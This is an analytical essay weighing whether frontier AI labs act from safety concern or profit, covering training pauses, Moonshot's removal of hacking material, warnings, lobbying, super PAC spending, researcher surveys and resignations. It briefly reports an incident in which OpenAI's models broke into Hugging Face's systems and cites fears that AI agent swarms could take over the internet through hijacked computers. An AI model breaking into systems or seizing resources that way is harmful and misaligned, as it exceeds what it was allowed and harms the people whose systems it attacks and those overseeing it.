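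Moonshot had little reason to worry about the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which it launched in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model came close to the American frontier on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind on an independent British test of hacking skills. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

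A company that promotes itself with benchmark results would normally want the higher score, so the removal fits the safety explanation. It is also the only one of these cases with a published measure of lost capability. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, because that 9.5-point loss was only about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement the unfiltered version would have made.

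A lower score on one hacking test also wouldn't necessarily reduce Moonshot's sales. Most customers want help with writing software or office work, and a business may prefer a supplier that can show it has taken care. A reputation for reducing misuse could help Moonshot with regulators in China and abroad. However, a skilled user may be able to restore some of the missing knowledge by training the model further. The company therefore made a small sacrifice for an uncertain benefit, as we might expect from a company that cares somewhat about safety or one that mostly wants to be seen to care.

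### Which way the cases fell

The table treats the Mythos restriction and the release of Fable 5 as a single case, because the second decision ended the first.

| Decision | Which way it fell | What caution cost or would have cost | Best rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, then takes him back (2023) | Revenue | Most of the staff, and perhaps the company | The dispute was about honesty, and holding out would have moved the work to Microsoft |
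| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Revenue | A pause, potentially of years | Pausing alone would have put less careful companies in front |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Safety | About two months of general sales | Advertising, or a shortage of chips |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August 2026) | Safety | Two weeks on models meant for release, and a longer wait for the largest run | Repairs, legal risk and keeping staff |
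| OpenAI pauses training again (September 2026) | Safety | 11 days and an abandoned run | A second incident would have alarmed investors |
| Moonshot removes hacking material (October 2026) | Safety | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Few customers pay for that skill |

Labs chose safety in four cases and revenue in two. Adding Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025 would make it six to two. Labs chose safety too often for all talk of it to be dismissed as being for show. But the count doesn't give the probability that a lab will choose safety next time, because the cases differ greatly in what was at stake.

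These decisions differ most clearly in the length of the delay. A counterpart to Mythos for general release came about two months later, and OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month combined. Companies have accepted short delays of known length, or delays they could end themselves. Anthropic's old pledge could have required a pause of years. This was the one case where a company faced a delay of unknown length, and Anthropic changed the pledge before it applied.

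Whether rivals could overtake a company matters for the same reason. A company loses its lead by delaying only if the delay is longer than the lead. On Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic had a lead of about seven months, so it could hold Mythos back for two and stay ahead. No company has a lead of several years, so Anthropic would almost certainly have lost its position by keeping the old pledge. The size of OpenAI's lead in August, if it had one, is unknown, which makes its pauses somewhat better evidence of concern about safety than the Mythos restriction. Freedman expects the length and strength of such efforts to depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

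Those pressures are large. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The labs need profits to repay that investment, and customers can switch to cheaper open-weight models. In a later post, OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic used the same argument to justify dropping its pledge, but OpenAI made it after pausing.

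OpenAI paused twice, both times after an incident. Companies don't always wait for something to go wrong, since Anthropic restricted Mythos and Moonshot filtered its data as precautions. But these precautions limited only a release or a skill. In this small set of cases, a company announced a halt to frontier training only after an incident. An incident makes the danger easier to prove to colleagues and investors, but it also makes inaction more expensive, so it strengthens both the safety motive and the profit motive. The most informative future case would be a company halting for a long time without a prior incident, while a rival was close enough to overtake it.

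Anthropic's stated aims also make it difficult to call any of these decisions a sacrifice. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to show that companies can build AI carefully "and succeed commercially", and to make safety something on which they compete. If Anthropic achieves this, customers will reward caution, and the profit and safety explanations will predict the same decisions more often. That would be good for safety, but it would leave researchers with fewer decisions that could test one explanation against the other.

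### Decisions that left no record

The count also depends on which decisions outsiders hear about. Companies publicise their restraint, and all four cases on the safety side became known largely through the companies' own announcements. Companies rarely announce a decision to go ahead despite a warning, so it becomes public only if somebody leaks it, resigns over it or sues.

Suppose a lab faces 100 conflicts between safety and revenue and chooses safety in 30 of them. It announces 12 of those 30, and journalists uncover 6 of the 70 in which it chose revenue. Of the 18 decisions on the public record, 12 favored safety, which is two-thirds, also the proportion in the table, even though the lab chose safety in only 30% of all cases.

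The record can also understate how cautious companies are. A manager may reject a dangerous product in a meeting, or an engineer may never propose it because everyone knows it would be rejected, and companies don't announce these decisions. Google's decision to hold back LaMDA, for example, attracted little attention until ChatGPT had shown how large the market was. Companies may also keep some refusals quiet because describing the capabilities involved could help attackers.

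Collecting further famous cases would not correct for this, since they would have the same bias. Researchers need a list of decisions drawn up before the outcomes were known. Anthropic's Risk Reports could help, because the company has to explain its decisions to continue as well as any decision to stop. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and that it must get independent review of the reports only under narrow conditions.

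OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. With this documentation for every run, an auditor could count how many raised serious concerns, how many of those the company delayed, and for how long. The auditor could also compare runs that took place close to a competitor's release with runs that didn't. A company that cared only about safety would delay equally often in both groups, while one that cared mainly about revenue would find fewer reasons to delay when a competitor was close to a release.

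## Public warnings and lobbying

AI companies keep most of their decisions private, but they often warn publicly about the dangers of AI. Warnings are easy to make, so a company that calls its own products dangerous could be sincere, strategic or both. Its lobbying and campaign spending offer a partial check on what it says, because they show which rules it wants and how much it will pay to get them.

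### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, even OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

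On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown outright. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

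1. Frontier labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other labs. The second step needs the whole industry and probably legal changes, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

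Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours to support a joint slowdown, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Their agreement is weak evidence of concern, because it commits none of them to anything until there is a slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

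*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also took steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

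OpenAI had halted frontier training only after incidents, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted this delay. That makes the delay better evidence for the safety explanation than OpenAI's pauses. But six weeks is short, Anthropic had just raised a record sum, and it had disclosed several smaller incidents of its own earlier in the year.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Trent writes that Anthropic doesn't need a new marketing department because it already has one in "existential risk". The reasoning is that an AI clever enough to threaten humanity must also be able to do a customer's paperwork. If marketing fully explained these warnings, companies would mostly warn about dangers that make their products look good, and would do so when they had something to sell.

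Some warnings are more likely to attract customers than others. A model that is too good at finding software flaws is frightening, but it also appeals to anyone who has software to secure. A model that ignores its instructions and attacks strangers is much harder to sell, especially to a bank that wants to give it access to customers' accounts. Amodei's essay relies mostly on the second kind of danger, but his main example was a competitor's failure, and he mentioned Anthropic's own incidents more briefly.

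The timing of the warnings looks suspicious because, as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) points out, both companies needed fresh capital and were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the Hugging Face incident happened in the same few months, so a sincere person would also have spoken up then. Amodei's sequel helps distinguish financial motives from sincere concern, since he published it after the share sale and combined it with a delay to Anthropic's next model. If Anthropic had only wanted to impress buyers of its new shares, it could have stopped at the first essay.

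Anthropic still has shareholders to please. The Straits Times reports that its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, after falling below the offering price the week before. If the announcement caused the rise, caution was profitable that day. One morning's trading can't establish the cause, because other news may have moved the shares. A proper test would subtract the movement of similar companies' shares and repeat the comparison for many warnings.

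Warnings can also damage a company politically. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, who thinks the companies underestimated how much people hate data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Frontier labs need local permission to build data centres, so frightening the public is a strange way to advertise. It could still help the labs if it impresses business customers and voters' anger falls mostly on other companies' data centres.

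Alexander argues that the corporate plots people imagine would be "incredibly dumb". Amodei's worries predate Anthropic, as his 2013 discussion with MIRI shows, but the company may still find them useful for marketing.

### Do they distract from present harms?

A second suspicion is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate had returned to existential risk while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI systems that help to kill people. ABC News, which carried the story, says companies would also rather avoid discussing data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking.

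The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk distracts people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

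The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction warnings use it up. But people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can work on both. A committee with time for ten hearings that spends four on superintelligence has six left for everything else, even if its members care as much about surveillance as before. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Researchers could test for distraction in politics by comparing how much time committees, newspapers and regulators spend on present harms before and after a wave of warnings.

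If companies hoped that warnings about superintelligence would distract people from AI data centres, the local votes of autumn 2026 suggest they failed. After weeks of prominent warnings, voters rejected the data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Military use is a better example of a neglected harm than hacking, because a real hacking incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Anthropic has confronted military use by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier mainly covers how fast labs build AI and how well outsiders can check them. A lab could comply with all three of the plan's steps while its models helped to choose military targets.

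### The argument about regulatory capture

According to Alexander, the most popular suspicion is that companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

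A law can avoid this by exempting small companies, and Amodei has asked for that. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stresses the need to reduce burdens on smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. This counts against the simplest claim of regulatory capture. But an exemption doesn't help a company that is just behind the leaders and large enough to fall under the law, which is the kind of competitor that most threatens Anthropic.

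Cowen agrees with his co-blogger, the economist Alex Tabarrok, that the standard model of regulatory capture doesn't apply, because the heads of AI companies care more about beating each other than about controlling the regulator. Timothy Carney, a Washington Examiner columnist, also dislikes the word "capture", but his reason is that it implies somebody else wrote the rules. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) calls big business the "father of the regulations", though he still considers the result "regulatory robbery".

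Carney's point depends on who wrote the rules. California state senator Scott Wiener proposed the first major American bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The companies' current proposals for federal law fit Carney's description much better, because the heads of several labs are outlining the rules themselves.

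Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects Anthropic to revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off the share sale. Because Karpf already accepts that Amodei is sincere, his objection is harder to answer with evidence of sincerity. Alexander's best evidence is that independent experts are worried too, which suggests that companies didn't invent the danger. This doesn't refute Karpf, because a company's preferred remedy can be self-serving even when the danger is real.

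Karpf's most convincing argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can fine the banks. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators a comparable salary, the evaluators depend on the company they are checking. Karpf also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any power held over it by METR, the AI safety nonprofit that now evaluates the company.

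METR has published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This is weak evidence of METR's independence, because the finding supports the case for slowing the company down but would also please an investor who wants rapid progress. A finding that stopped Anthropic from releasing a model would be a more revealing test.

Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The first essay proposes that governments require evaluators at every frontier lab, and the sequel proposes writing that requirement into law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for government power to block or deter dangerous deployments, and the leading companies would be among the first affected.

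In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies want to be exempt from existing antitrust law, state laws, and liability for the harm they cause. She attributes this to the habits of an industry that grew up with legal immunity for internet platforms, to ignorance of the law, and to incentives potentially worth trillions of dollars. She prefers many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, because a company that captured a single federal agency would still face the others.

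Amodei's sequel, published two months later, rejects two of those exemptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Teachout's charge therefore fits Anthropic less well than it fits the companies and investors who want to override state law.

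Antitrust is a harder problem for Amodei. Suppose two labs each earn $15 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it on training their next models, because neither dares to spend less than the other. That leaves each with $5 billion. If they agree to halve their training budgets, each keeps $10 billion, but customers wait longer for better models. A company could sign such an agreement because it feared AI or because it wanted more profit. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

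Teachout warns in an essay that such coordination could create a cartel, and says that companies can share safety information without permission to collude. That is true, but a joint slowdown requires more than sharing information. A public body could reduce the danger by setting the pace while leaving companies free to compete on price and newcomers free to enter. Companies that mainly wanted a cartel would presumably resist those conditions. AI companies' continued heavy investment in computing power suggests that they haven't formed a cartel yet.

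Teachout also relies too much on investors. She expects that if a company tells them its product could destroy civilisation, they won't buy the shares, and the company won't build the product. Anthropic's prospectus warned of such risks, and investors bought the shares anyway. Investors may not believe the warning. Even if they do, they can lose at most the price of their shares, while everyone else bears the rest of the damage.

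### What the companies supported

A company's position on a bill is a better test of its views than its essays, because it has to respond to particular duties. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and answer in court for catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and said Congress should deal with the matter. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made some of those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024.

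A year later, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to certain federal or European arrangements. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, at first complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it after the governor signed it.

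The sharpest disagreement concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without creating federal rules to replace state ones. Amodei publicly opposed this, whereas OpenAI had asked the Trump administration that spring for relief from state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

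| Position | How it suited the company | What it cost or risked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supports SB 1047 after changes | Lawmakers had already weakened the enforcement | Liability for catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53 | It already published a safety framework, and rivals would have to do so too | Very little |
| Anthropic opposes pre-emption | States could keep binding less careful rivals | Trouble with an administration that disliked AI regulation, and 50 sets of rules |
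| Anthropic wants government power to block deployments | The power would also apply to rivals | Its own best model could be the first to be blocked |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | It avoided new duties and liability | Its reputation among people worried about safety |
| OpenAI seeks relief from state laws | One set of rules is cheaper to follow than 50 | The same reputation |

OpenAI's positions on these laws mostly suited its business, while Anthropic's were more mixed. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives, because the law mainly required what the company already did. Its opposition to pre-emption is stronger evidence, because a single national standard would have simplified its business too, and agreeing with the administration would have been easier. Amodei's China policy again suits both commercial and security motives. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and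 export controls that Amodei supports. They would hold back Chinese labs, which would help American security if Amodei is right, and Anthropic's sales either way.

### Lobbying and election money

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

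These totals are weak evidence of motive. American disclosure forms list the sums and the subjects, but not whether the lobbyists wanted to strengthen a bill or kill it. The sums are also tiny. Anthropic spent about two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue.

Election spending is more informative because each side chose its candidates openly. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards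 and depends heavily on funding from Anthropic.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge notes that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a nonprofit in the network couldn't be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because money given for one purpose frees an organisation's other funds for other uses.

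The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores ran. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future disliked. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge, using federal records, counts a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

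After that the industry grew more careful. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's affiliates made one large bet, spending $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Trackers put total spending by all AI super PACs at between $72 million and $79 million. According to Gage, committees that favoured safety or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million, and those on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *AISN #85* that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

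These alliances fit poorly with the theory that frontier labs want regulation as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI is one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply, yet its president, Greg Brockman, is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict rules. A defender of the theory could reply that Leading the Future wants a federal law too, one that would override stricter state laws, and that the two camps disagree only about which law would suit them. That may be true, but a theory that explains both positions can't predict which one a company will take. Brockman also gave his own money, so the donation is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's policy.

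Neither side spent very much by the standard of costly signals. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $40 million in a little over five hours. The Brockmans' $25 million is less than a thousandth of the value of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI. Political hostility may have hurt Anthropic more, as some members of Congress now accuse it of using safety to exclude competitors, but nobody can measure that harm in dollars.

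### Sincere and profitable

Suppose Anthropic's policy staff sincerely support ten rules, of which five would help the business and five would hurt it. If executives approve lobbying for all five that help the business and only one that hurts it, the lobbyists can always tell the truth, but profit will still explain most of what the company asks for. A list of the rules that staff proposed and executives rejected would reveal this, but interviews with the lobbyists wouldn't.

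Amodei wants safety to be profitable. In his second essay, he says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution helps Anthropic hire, and other labs become more cautious to compete for staff. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes its competitors hurry too, and he thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still far from good enough.

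The length of Anthropic's waiting period helps separate belief from profit as motives. The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to build its successors, but Anthropic has adopted 14. Belief is a good explanation for having a waiting period at all, and competition for keeping it so short, although Anthropic may simply be starting cautiously with a new procedure.

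Amodei says the period may get longer. If Anthropic extends it to 60 days while its competitors have none, belief will have had more influence than the current figure indicates. If Anthropic waits for a law or for its competitors to match it, competition determines the lab's pace, however worried its leaders are.

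## Surveys, interviews and resignations

The heads of AI companies have to be careful what they say because investors, customers and regulators are listening. Their staff have less need to be careful, and there are enough AI researchers to survey. Staff can also resign, which is usually a much greater sacrifice than making a statement.

### How many researchers fear a catastrophe

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, with Katja Grace leading each survey. It ran the latest one in 2024 and published the report in September 2026. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers answered, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The share who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority rose from 49%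 in 2016 to 72%.

The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The response rate was 15%, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. On most versions of the question, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5%.

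Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply. In the worst case, if nobody who ignored the invitation would have put the risk at 5% or more, only about 7% of the researchers invited hold that view. That is very unlikely, because respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines had no special reason to take part, yet they gave the same median as everyone else. However, their estimates carry less authority because they had given the question so little thought.

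Fear of AI is common among people who own no part of a frontier lab. But most of them make no decisions at these labs, so their fear is weak evidence about why the labs act as they do.

### What worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) seems to contradict AI Impacts. It uses a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. The survey was first published in 2025 as *Visions, values, voices*. About 7,600 people started it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Only 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

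Both results can be right, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but considers a flood of fake news certain may well name the fake news. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since it had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to about 12%, slightly more than malicious use, although the true share is lower if some answers fall into two categories.

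AI Impacts objects to the 4% response rate in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and to the exclusion of a fifth of the completed responses. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, treats researchers as forecasters and so hides how uncertain they are.

Most respondents also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). This gives the ideological explanation some support, since belief in AGI goes with both a desire for speed and fear of the risks, as it did in Altman's early writing. But this is only a correlation, and people may believe AGI is inevitable because they already like fast progress.

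O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The frontier labs pursue AGI anyway, so something other than the typical researcher's priorities must determine theirs.

### Company and university researchers

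If working for a company changes what researchers think, company researchers should answer differently from university researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found some differences, but most were small.

| Answer | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% |
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
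| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |

Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent in each group put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

The question about training data is the best test of whether respondents' views follow their employers' financial interests, because companies save a lot of money by not asking for permission. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of industry respondents would let companies train on anything publicly available, compared with 20% of the British public, and that academics' views were close to the public's. People who work for companies therefore seem slightly more likely to hold the view that benefits their employers.

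AI companies have trained on enormous amounts of public material without asking permission, although 43% of company researchers think they should have to ask. Profit explains the companies' conduct well but is a poor explanation of what their researchers believe. Companies can act against their researchers' views as long as the researchers keep doing the work.

These comparisons need caution. With about 50 categories of worry, two or three would show a "significant" difference between companies and universities by chance. Only 23% of the respondents worked in industry or government, and "industry" includes a bank's fraud team as well as OpenAI. A survey of frontier lab staff might produce quite different results.

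### What staff say in interviews

Interviews can reveal pressures that a questionnaire misses. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is a study of people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. People who raised a problem often took a personal risk. Launch dates and sales targets can create these difficulties even when no manager is hostile to ethics.

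*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the AI safety community instead. It argues that the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce a shared set of beliefs. If this is right, safety researchers are under pressure too, though of a different kind. Someone whose friends, grants and job offers all come from one community may have a lot to lose by disagreeing with it.

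For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers in 2025 and interviewed 25, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Lab staff and academics disagreed about how close this was. Most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Lab staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. One academic said raising it at a university meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

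The interviewees offered several reasons for the split. Lab staff had watched the models improve closely and had seen earlier objections fail. "Deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, so the labs may collect people who already hold these views. Sceptics added that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Only this last explanation concerns profit. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's models suggests that the lab staff's view has since held up better, so their belief probably rested partly on evidence. The four former lab researchers had seen the models but no longer worked for the companies, so their answers might have helped to separate these explanations. They had mixed views about the path ahead, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

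Interviewees mentioned money more often when discussing releases. In ten interviews, people expected financial pressure to push labs to sell models that can do AI research instead of keeping them for internal use. A start-up founder said that superintelligence is the main concern for many researchers, while the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". That difference would explain how employees can sincerely misdescribe their company's motives.

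The sample leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, and others had written about self-improving AI. Field and colleagues sought out dissenters, but researchers who find the topic silly were presumably less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

### Two expensive resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. According to Alexander, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the threat to departing employees' equity after journalists reported it, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

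Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million views of his post within two days. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars.

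In terms of costly signals, *c* was large in both cases. Someone who wanted only attention could have kept the money and criticised the company more quietly, or later. Coxon, for example, could have published the same post after collecting his shares in November. But his sacrifice also made people more willing to believe him, so a gain in reputation offset part of his loss. The same is true of Kokotajlo, whose refusal helped make him a public figure. Millions of dollars is still a lot to give up for a reputation that neither man could be sure of getting.

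Their resignations are therefore good evidence that some of the people who build AI are afraid of it. They are also evidence against the companies' version of the safety explanation, since both men had worked inside a lab that promised caution and decided that it wasn't cautious enough. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but not fake. In his account, safety researchers are sincere, but competition determines how fast AI is developed.

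In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he also wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that many leaders give milder warnings to the press than they do in private. If so, the companies understate their fear in public, which makes it less likely that the warnings are advertising. However, this is one former employee's testimony, and Coxon now campaigns for a slowdown. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

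The reasons for other departures are less clear. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards team, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its pledge to pause. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that many commentators suspected compromises on safety. But Sharma warned in his letter of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and the timing doesn't show that his resignation was connected to the pledge.

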